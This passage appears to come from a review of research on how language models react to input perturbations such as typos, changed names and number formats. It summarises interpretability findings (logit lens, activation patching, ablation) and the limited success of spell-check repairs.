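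Han and colleagues studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find the source of answer flips that occur when a name changes or "$5" becomes "5 dollars". One of their three techniques, the logit lens, reads a provisional prediction from every layer. The predictions for the original and altered versions diverged at earlier layers in problems where the answer flipped than in problems where it didn't.

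The second technique, activation patching, copies activations from the original run into the altered run, one layer at a time, to see whether the right answer returns. The right answer returned for 43 of 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models. In line with this, their targeted repairs fixed 12% of the flips in Llama, compared with 7% in Qwen and 5% in Mistral.

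The third technique, ablation, switches off parts of a layer. Switching off one type of component restored the right answer in 46 of Llama's 60 flips, at an average of about five different layers. Since so many different disturbances restored the right answer, Llama may have been close to choosing it anyway, and its flips may not come from a fault in one place.

Han and colleagues sorted the failures by model, not by kind of change, so their analysis can't show whether changed names and changed number formats cause failures for different reasons. But it suggests that the same set of changes can disrupt different models in different ways.

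*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of character error, two types of random replacement, synonyms and shuffling. It tested four versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models only had to predict and continue Wikipedia text, so the results concern language processing more than reasoning.

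Randomly replacing 30% of tokens changed GPT-2's output about as much as randomly replacing 30% of whole words, but it made the text much harder for the model to predict. In the early layers, typing errors lowered the estimated number of independent directions in which the activations vary, while random tokens raised it.

These patterns were only partly consistent across models. Some of the differences may also come from tokenization, since a misspelt word can take up more tokens and shift the position of everything after it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparisons of clean and altered activations.

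### From different causes to different properties

Models' scores under typing errors and distractors could be closely related even if the two do harm in different ways, typing errors by breaking up words and distractors by leading the model to pick the wrong facts. Models trained on more text will have seen more misspellings and more word problems, so they may be better at handling both. If this general advantage accounted for 70% of the variation in each score and the rest was unrelated, the correlation would be 0.7. Under the bell-curve formula given earlier, the model that did better with typing errors would then also do better with distractors in about three out of four pairs of models.

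Two perturbations can also do harm for the same reason and still produce scores that are barely related. Typing errors and extra spaces, for example, may both do harm by splitting text into unfamiliar fragments. But models split text differently, so typing errors might be worse for one model and extra spaces for another, as they were for Qwen3 8B and Claude Opus 4.5, respectively, in Brittlebench.

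How many robustness scores a tester should report depends on how scores vary across many models, so evidence about causes can't determine the number. That evidence is more useful for predicting which repairs will work. If typing errors do harm by breaking up words, correcting the spelling should help against typing errors but not against distractors.

Even then, the repair may fail. When Zhu and colleagues ran a spell-checker on reading-comprehension questions, it recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B had lost to neighbouring-key errors. With swapped letters, it lowered accuracy further because it sometimes changed a misspelt word into the wrong real word. Asking the model to correct the text itself reduced accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed for the answer. Spell-checkers also cannot detect swapped digits,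 such as 61 in place of 16.
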